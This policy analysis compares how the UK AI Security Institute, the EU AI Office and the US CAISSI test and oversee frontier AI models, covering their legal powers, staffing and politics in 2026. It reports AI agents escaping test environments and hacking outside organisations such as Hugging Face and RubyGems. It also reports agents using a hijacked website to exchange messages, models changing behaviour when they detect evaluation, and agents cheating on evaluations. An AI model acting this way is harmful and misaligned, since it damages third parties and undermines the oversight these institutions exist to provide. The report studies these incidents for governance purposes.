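Disagreement about safety is the hardest of the three to observe. AISI could conclude that a model is dangerous, the company could release it anyway, and the public might never learn that they had differed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which includes AISI among six AI governance arrangements, borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under that definition, an overseer must be able to observe conduct, require the other party to justify it, and impose consequences. AISI can often observe a company's conduct, but it can only request a justification and cannot impose consequences.

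### The bill that has not arrived

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 intended to change this. Its then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The campaign group ControlAI noted in 2025 that the government had also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. ControlAI proposed going further and making it an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. By then, officials were drafting a bill on frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. More than two years after the election, Britain still has no such law.

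By October 2025 ministers were avoiding the commitment. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd, a minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medicine, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banking. This approach suits a tool that recommends treatments, but it does much less about a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks, because the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use. The Tony Blair Institute saw merits in relying on existing regulators but warned that many lacked the resources, powers and technical expertise for AI.

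Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 reopened the question. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The White House request became public the next day. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that at the Labour conference soon afterwards, however, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human control, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there.

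John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated English law. The owners of unlicensed material can sue a developer that trains on it, which is different from a prohibition. Even if Narayan were right, AISI would be no better off, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in other countries and sell them in Britain. A ban on training in Britain would give the government no right to inspect anything.

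On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to act, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day concerned incidents more than access. The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would plan for emergencies involving AI agents. The bill mainly covers organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres. Unless ministers extend it to AI developers, a new reporting duty might fall on a hospital attacked by an AI agent but not on the company that built the agent.

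In the same speech, Narayan compared AISI with Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that new laws are useless without expert institutions. That is a fair conclusion and supports funding AISI, but the 1833 inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish breaches. AISI has more than 100 technical experts but cannot enter a company without its permission.

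Byrne's committee questioned officials on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he said they had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". Eleven days later the Treasury announced the £120 million. Its plan funded testing, research and technical standards but did not include powers for AISI. The committee's November report listed ten gaps, the second of which was the lack of powers over access. The others included the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of power to halt a deployment and of protection for whistleblowers.

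In a letter dated 29 November, the directors of the AI Security Institute (2026) warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this passage to senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

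The letter prompted Burnham to announce a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and to set out four principles for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and he suggested that some of them might work inside the companies. An advisory body that can present its findings to a prime minister has influence beyond its legal powers.

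Burnham still did not propose to compel anyone. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. At the hearing, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether companies would really follow the principles. Burnham answered that the idea of guardrails had come partly from his conversations with the companies, some of which were worried themselves. Their leaders may be worried, but a company can still decide that a particular document is too sensitive to show.

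### Would legal powers damage cooperation?

The main argument against compelling companies to cooperate is that AISI already receives things that would be hard to require by law. AISI says its close collaborations with companies give it "privileged access" to how they develop their models and let it support their safety decisions. A statute could require companies to hand over versions without safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but only if the people drafting it knew that testers needed them. In two years, testers may most need something nobody has thought of yet. Companies that face fines might also have lawyers check every conversation between their engineers and AISI, and provide only what the law requires.

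This argument has considerable merit, particularly for the early stages of research, when an engineer's offhand remark can save a tester a week. It is weaker as a case for giving the institute no legal powers. Parliament could set a minimum requirement, such as access to every frontier model a fixed number of days before its British release, and leave everything else to voluntary agreement. It could also give enforcement to another body, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, to keep it separate from testing. ControlAI's proposal to make AISI itself the regulator would combine the two roles, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

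The voluntary system protects cooperation less well than its defenders suppose. AISI lost access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models in September 2026, although it had done nothing to antagonise either company. Ministers also have their own reasons to avoid offending the companies. In the budget package that gave AISI its £120 million, the government allocated £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI and the credits may do a lot of good, but they make it more awkward for the government to threaten the two companies with fines.

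A more serious difficulty for supporters of a law is that firms based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and British courts cannot in practice reach them. But Britain controls its own market. It could forbid a company to offer a model to British customers until AISI had tested it, which would give a large developer some reason to comply. Such a rule would have covered the cases in 2024 and 2025 when companies, free to decide what to share, gave AISI access late or not at all.

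It would have helped much less in the 17 days of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British demand for their models and an American request to withhold them, and they could have satisfied both governments by launching in Britain later. AISI would then have tested the models after Americans were already using them, and British companies would have waited for the newest tools, including those that find weaknesses in their own computer systems. Once a Chinese developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, AISI can test it without permission, but a ban on British sales would not remove the copies.

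Access also does not guarantee an informative test. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. With a legal right of access, AISI would still face that research problem, which takes skilled staff and computing power. AISI has both, so a minimum right of access would probably help Britain more than the next 50 engineers. But testing the models that American agencies want to see first would still depend heavily on an understanding with the US government.

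## European Union: legal powers with slow recruitment

The European Union already has the legal right of access that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes, take a model off the European market and fine its developer. The OECD policy database entry *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the office as the sole authority supervising these developers in the EU.

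The office began enforcing the rules with 71 people in two units, and the next large group of recruits will not start until 2027. In the first four months, its only publicly known formal step against any company was to request information.

### The powers and their triggers

The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market its "provider". Four articles set out what the Commission can do to one:

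| Article | Power | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A need to check whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information under Article 91 was insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A breach of the provider's duties, or a serious systemic risk |
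| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of information, access or a required measure |

The duties behind these powers have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to meet these duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so some models in daily use do not have to comply yet.

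The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to guidance cited by Wilson Sonsini. If these fail, the Commission can request information under Article 91 without evidence of wrongdoing. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request, but in practice the Commission first sends a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it doesn't answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also interview company staff during investigations, Fortune reported.

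An evaluation under Article 92 needs engineers as well as lawyers. The Commission can access the model through an API, the interface programmers use to send it requests, or ask for deeper access, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can check ordinary compliance this way only after it has asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It can act sooner to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. Before August 2026, the EU depended on developers offering access. Anthropic, for instance, had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

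The Commission is often legally required to request information before a test, so four months of letters don't necessarily mean that it is timid.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission needs technical staff to run the evaluation first. The Act sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, but a ban would be hard to defend in court without test results to support it.

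If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter early. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle in the same way. This may be the fastest way to change a provider's conduct, since nobody has to prove an infringement.

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory owe 30% of a year's sales. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the full 3% or €15 million to those refusals too. The 7% that some accounts mention is for prohibited uses of AI, such as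 social scoring, not for breaches of model providers' duties.

The powers also give companies a reason to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that the others should expect more requests for information. Meta was the best-known company that had not signed.

### Staff and money

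The AI Office has grown since it opened, though more slowly than it planned:

| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to supervising models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | about 85 | about 30 implementing the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in the safety unit |
| End of July 2026 | | 71 in the safety and compliance units together |
| During 2027 (planned) | | about 40 more in the two units |

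If the rounded totals are roughly right, the office had gained about 15 people by June 2026, though it had planned to recruit 35 by the end of 2025. Some recruits may have replaced people who left, but the team still grew by less than half the planned number in more than twice the time.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the compliance and safety units. This is a better measure of the capacity to oversee frontier AI than the whole-office total, which also covers unrelated work, but it still includes people who work on rules for other kinds of AI. The Next Web reported in late July that the safety unit, which has the new powers, had 36 staff, slightly below the "over 40" that Commissioner Virkkunen gave in June. The two figures may count vacancies or temporary staff differently. Virkkunen said most of the unit had technical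 backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

A total of about 165 has also circulated, but it is not a headcount. It comes from Nair (2026), a machine-written article in *The Enforcement Desk*, and appears to be the 125 staff of autumn 2025 plus 40 planned posts. None of those posts had been filled when the article appeared in August 2026.

The 40 posts come from the European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They are probably the same as the 38 extra people that Fortune reported in July, since the numbers and the purpose nearly match. If so, none of the 38 had started when the powers took effect, so they could not have caused any change in what companies disclosed that August. That would make it simpler to compare disclosure before and after the law.

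The EU also gave the AI Office more to supervise before the new staff arrived. The AI Omnibus, which the Commission had estimated would require 53 extra posts, has become law. It makes the office responsible for products that companies build on their own models and for AI inside the largest online platforms.

Budget figures are scarcer. In 2025, Transformer reported a budget of €46.5 million, based on figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of AISI's initial funding, but comparing it with AISI's annual budget would require knowing how many years it covers. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028-2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment.

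### Why recruitment is slow

EU institutions pay on fixed scales. AI Office posts advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI, where technical staff at the top companies can earn seven-figure packages.

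The pay gap between Brussels and AISI is narrower than it looks. AISI's top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 after British income tax and national insurance, or roughly $120,000 at the 2025 exchange rate. The EU's own tax and pension contributions would reduce the Brussels figure, so London probably still pays more. But pay alone doesn't seem to explain why AISI hired so much faster.

The hiring procedure is a more likely cause. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, says it takes several months and that candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. The July 2026 notice shows why it takes so long. An applicant has to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and send the AI Office a separate form by 8 September. When a post comes up, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite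 those applicants to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. Since the posts are for 2027, a successful applicant could start four to sixteen months after the deadline.

The terms are also modest for people with other offers. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join in function group IV, the highest of the EU's four groups of contract staff, and paralegals in group III. EU rules class them as contract staff "for auxiliary tasks", although they would enforce the AI Act. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total, so a researcher who left a permanent job elsewhere would be guaranteed only one year of work in Brussels.

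The six-year limit means the office will always have to replace staff. With 40 such posts and everyone staying the full six years, it would replace six or seven people a year on average. If they stayed three years, it would replace about 13. Each replacement would presumably go through the same months-long procedure, and the people who reached the limit would be those who knew the companies best.

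Applicants must be EU citizens and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Canadian researchers, who make up a large share of the field and can be hired by AISI. There is also pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that this was a written rule and thought it was more an implicit political wish. Many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris, according to Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface.

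The Commission could shorten its hiring procedure and stop considering national balance without raising pay, and probably without new legislation, so these problems would be easier to fix than the rest.

In autumn 2025, more than a year after it opened, the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024, and the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, by the end of July 2026. The office therefore prepared for enforcement largely without the adviser, who is meant to guide its model evaluations.

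The office also lost at least two staff to its British counterpart, AISI, in 2025, according to their LinkedIn profiles. Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way, from AISI to the EU's safety unit, and the office also attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Simon Möller from Google. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The office can recruit good people, but two departures are a noticeable loss for a team this size.

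### The first four months of enforcement

The incidents that would test the new powers came just before those powers took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before going public, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

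OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office under the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for failing to report. OpenAI may have reported the attack because the law required it, even without a penalty, or only because it wanted good relations with a regulator that would soon be able to impose fines. Hugging Face had already made the breach public.

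The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. EU competition law uses the same phrase for a request that a company can leave unanswered without a fine, which fits the two-step procedure that Euractiv describes.

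Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

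Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions.

The limits of the reporting duty became apparent in September, when independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents took over a German-language website to exchange messages.

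OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. The Act's definition of a serious incident centres on harm such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so an attempted break-in that damages nothing may not qualify. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel. The gap in reporting is awkward for a regulator because near misses are the warnings it most needs and the ones companies have the least reason to publish.

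The AI Office's interest in OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 14 October Virkkunen confirmed, without naming the companies, that the office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. These topics closely match the August questions, so some of the requests that became public in October may date from August.

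On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The sources said the Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

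### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may not be able to punish either company over the escaped agents. They escaped during tests, and Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments from the Euronews report.

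A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so by this reasoning the Act is enforceable for the attack on it.

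The comparison is intuitive, but it has the odd result that if two companies made the same mistake in containing an agent, only the one whose agent happened to reach a European customer would face a penalty. The comparison also explains why the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would address the carelessness itself, but it conflicts more directly with an exemption for research.

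Two details help the Commission. First, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent loose on the internet is in the real world, although a court might say that exception doesn't fit because OpenAI did not plan the escape as a test. Second, Arnold and Llerena describe the agents as built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. OpenAI would then have had the full duties of a provider for at least GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the exemption means for the unreleased model.

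Academic lawyers have also warned that the exemption is narrower than people assume. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish their models or code on platforms such as GitHub may be liable under the Act. This supports the general point that research is not completely exempt, but it has little bearing on an accidental escape because it concerns deliberate publication.

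The answer matters beyond these two cases. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If Scannell's reading is right, it is doubtful that this power covers models their developers are still testing, the stage at which AISI does some of its most useful work. The EU would then have strong powers over finished products but weak ones over companies' internal tests, from which the agents behind the summer's incidents escaped.

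### What compulsion has added

The clearest gain so far from the AI Office's legal powers is information. When OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily sent too little, the office could demand more, and both companies replied. It also sent some of its copyright requests to companies that had ignored informal ones. Without such powers, AISI could only have asked again. The companies' replies aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the office learned anything important from them.

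Legal pressure from outside the EU makes it harder to isolate the effect of the European law. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent the two companies its own legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. A company preparing such documents for the US regulator might well send more of them to EU regulators than it otherwise would.

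Companies have attributed some changes in their conduct to the Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with it, and that OpenAI said it was publishing summaries of its training data for the same reason. These statements are stronger evidence that the Act changed companies' conduct than most of the evidence that AISI has done so. But both changes are transparency measures, and a watermark does not prevent an agent from escaping a test environment.

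AISI has the better public record on safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic have described particular fixes that followed its findings. The closest comparable result that might be attributed to the EU is a framework for faster incident reporting, which OpenAI announced in mid-September, shortly after the Commission had warned developers to take such reporting seriously. However, the RubyGems revelations came between the warning and the announcement, and current and former employees of AI companies had been publicly criticising the companies, so the Commission can claim at most part of the credit.

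Lack of staff has probably limited the AI Office's use of its powers, though there is no public example of it dropping a test or case for that reason. Checking answers from 30 companies takes much longer than sending them similar questions. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, about fifteen weeks after its first requests. Complicated answers and the dispute over the exemption could also explain the wait.

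Formal investigations would strain the office further. If each of the two occupied eight people full time, they would take up more than a fifth of the 71 people in the enforcement units, not counting anyone needed for evaluations. Evaluations would also take time to prepare. If the AI Office had started building a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy on the day it gained its powers, and needed the same five months, the range would be ready in January 2027, at about the time the first of the 40 recruits could arrive. The office could hire outside evaluators instead, but Christoph notes that few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

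More testers would therefore let the Commission make better use of Articles 92 and 93 without a change in the law, but they would not settle how the research exemption applies. If the EU's courts agree with Scannell, the AI Office could demand access to any covered model on the European market, but it would need the company's consent or an amendment to the Act to examine a model still in the laboratory.

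## United States: a small budget and changing political control

The American testing centre, CAISSI, has less money than Britain's AISI and lacks the legal powers of the EU AI Office. Its influence depends largely on how the White House chooses to use it, which changed several times in 2026. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. But in September, the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models, which briefly put the United States ahead of Britain, even though CAISSI's budget is $10 million and Britain spends about eight times as much on AISI.

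### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

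On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Its testing work is still similar to AISI's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and comparisons of American and foreign models. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could lead it to side with the companies in a dispute with the EU AI Office.

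### Ten million dollars a year

Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked Congress for more. They gave NIST's total funding as $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The centre's share was at most about 18% of that AI money and 0.5% of the total.

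The centre's technical team is probably much smaller than AISI's. NIST's page on the centre gives no headcount, but its $10 million budget limits how many people it can employ. If the centre spent as much per technical employee as AISI does, it could support about 12. If it spent almost everything on people, at $250,000 each including overheads, it could employ 40. The number could be a little higher if other parts of NIST lend it staff.

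Pay is a problem here too. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

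### The events of 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director. Before he had finished onboarding, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Associated Press says Burns was hired and fired within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

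At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him. The invitation became public only in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes new duties for several security agencies, including a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws. Companies could also give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

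A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The centre could keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction followed growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

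The halt does not seem to have covered everything. NIST's page includes the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, or only for this report. The public mainly lost the centre's findings about American models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Sen. Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

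Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and the centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both articles probably describe the same change.

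### Closer to the White House

Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence under the new arrangement, because political officials could alter or suppress a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason for the move.

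No official is publicly known to have changed one of the centre's findings. But outsiders have had few findings to examine since June, so they would be unlikely to notice if one did. This makes the loss of independence more worrying than it would be at an institute that published regularly.

The case for greater influence is also reasonable. A testing body in a standards agency can produce an excellent report that nobody with power over AI policy reads. If its officials work beside Kratsios and Cairncross, a warning about a model could reach the people who negotiate with the model's developer the same day. Kratsios had already publicly supported more resources for the centre, but the extra money had not arrived by November.

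Working closer to the White House also exposes the centre to disputes there. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had acted too slowly. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar. The centre's officials were now formally under the Commerce Secretary but directed in practice by two White House officials, while a third official coordinated AI policy across the government.

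### What the centre achieved with few staff

The centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since its early days as the Safety Institute. Its best documented effect on an American company is the 2025 change to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic credited both the British and American testers, so it isn't clear how much the American team could have done alone.

The centre's best-known public reports are its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd's letter credits the centre with finding significant security vulnerabilities in these models, which gave businesses a reason to be careful about which model they adopted. The centre needed no agreement with DeepSeek to test the models, because they are open-weight. The reports therefore show the centre's technical skill, but they are weak evidence that voluntary agreements work.

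The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an anonymous online log, puts the total at more than 40 evaluations by June 2026. If that number is right, the centre spent less than $0.75 million per evaluation, even if all of its first $30 million went on evaluations. That would be cheap, but evaluations range from standard question sets to simulated attacks that take months to prepare. Forty short tests might reveal less than one test in an environment like AISI's Zero Energy range.

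The centre also helps other testers through its research blog, which has covered, for example, how AI agents cheat on evaluations. An agent that finds a test's answer online may look more capable than it is, and a published account helps any institute avoid the problem. This work costs little, but the centre can only do it if it is allowed to publish.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and others tasks to finish by 1 August, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. In August the White House had a framework for testing frontier models before release, but has not published it. Participating companies presumably know the terms, but the public can't check which models the framework covers, how long a review takes, or what happens when a model does badly.

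The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI has a role in the framework, Reuters reported in October, but the agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests are much larger.

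The framework is legally voluntary for companies, but in practice it may work more like a system of permits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to.

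Developers have good reasons to cooperate with a president who can award government contracts or restrict exports. Political support can therefore partly make up for a lack of legal power, and in September it also mattered more than AISI's larger staff and budget.

### How political support changes what money buys

The June instruction shrank the audience for the centre's work without cutting its budget, dismissing its testers or cancelling its agreements. Before June, an evaluation of an American model could inform other developers, independent researchers and companies deciding whether to use it, but afterwards it could inform only the government and perhaps the developer. Doubling the budget that month might have doubled the number of evaluations, but the extra ones would also have stayed private.

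The centre has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. But AISI published cyber results without giving away a usable attack, and the centre could probably publish many of its own findings in the same way.

The halt may also have made hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and the chance to publish is one of the few things a government laboratory can offer in place of a company salary. Dropping a director who had worked at Anthropic, whatever the reason, may have discouraged other people from that company from applying. If so, political decisions reduced the number of experts the government could hire on a given budget.

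Unstable political control does the most harm to slow projects, such as AISI's Zero Energy range. If new officials had changed AISI's priorities a month before the range was ready, most of the work would have been wasted. A manager who expects such changes will prefer short tests, even when the government would learn more from a longer project.

However, each tester is more valuable when the White House wants the results. A finding that reaches the president's advisers during a 30-day review could delay a dangerous release, whereas AISI has no power to delay one. Another million dollars for CAISI could therefore be worth more or less than a million for AISI from month to month, depending on whether the White House wants the results.

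### Authorising money and appropriating it

Congress funds a federal body in two steps. An authorising law creates the body or gives it duties, and usually sets how much money Congress may provide. Only an appropriations law, normally passed each year, provides the money. The centre has had appropriations for three years but no founding statute of its own.

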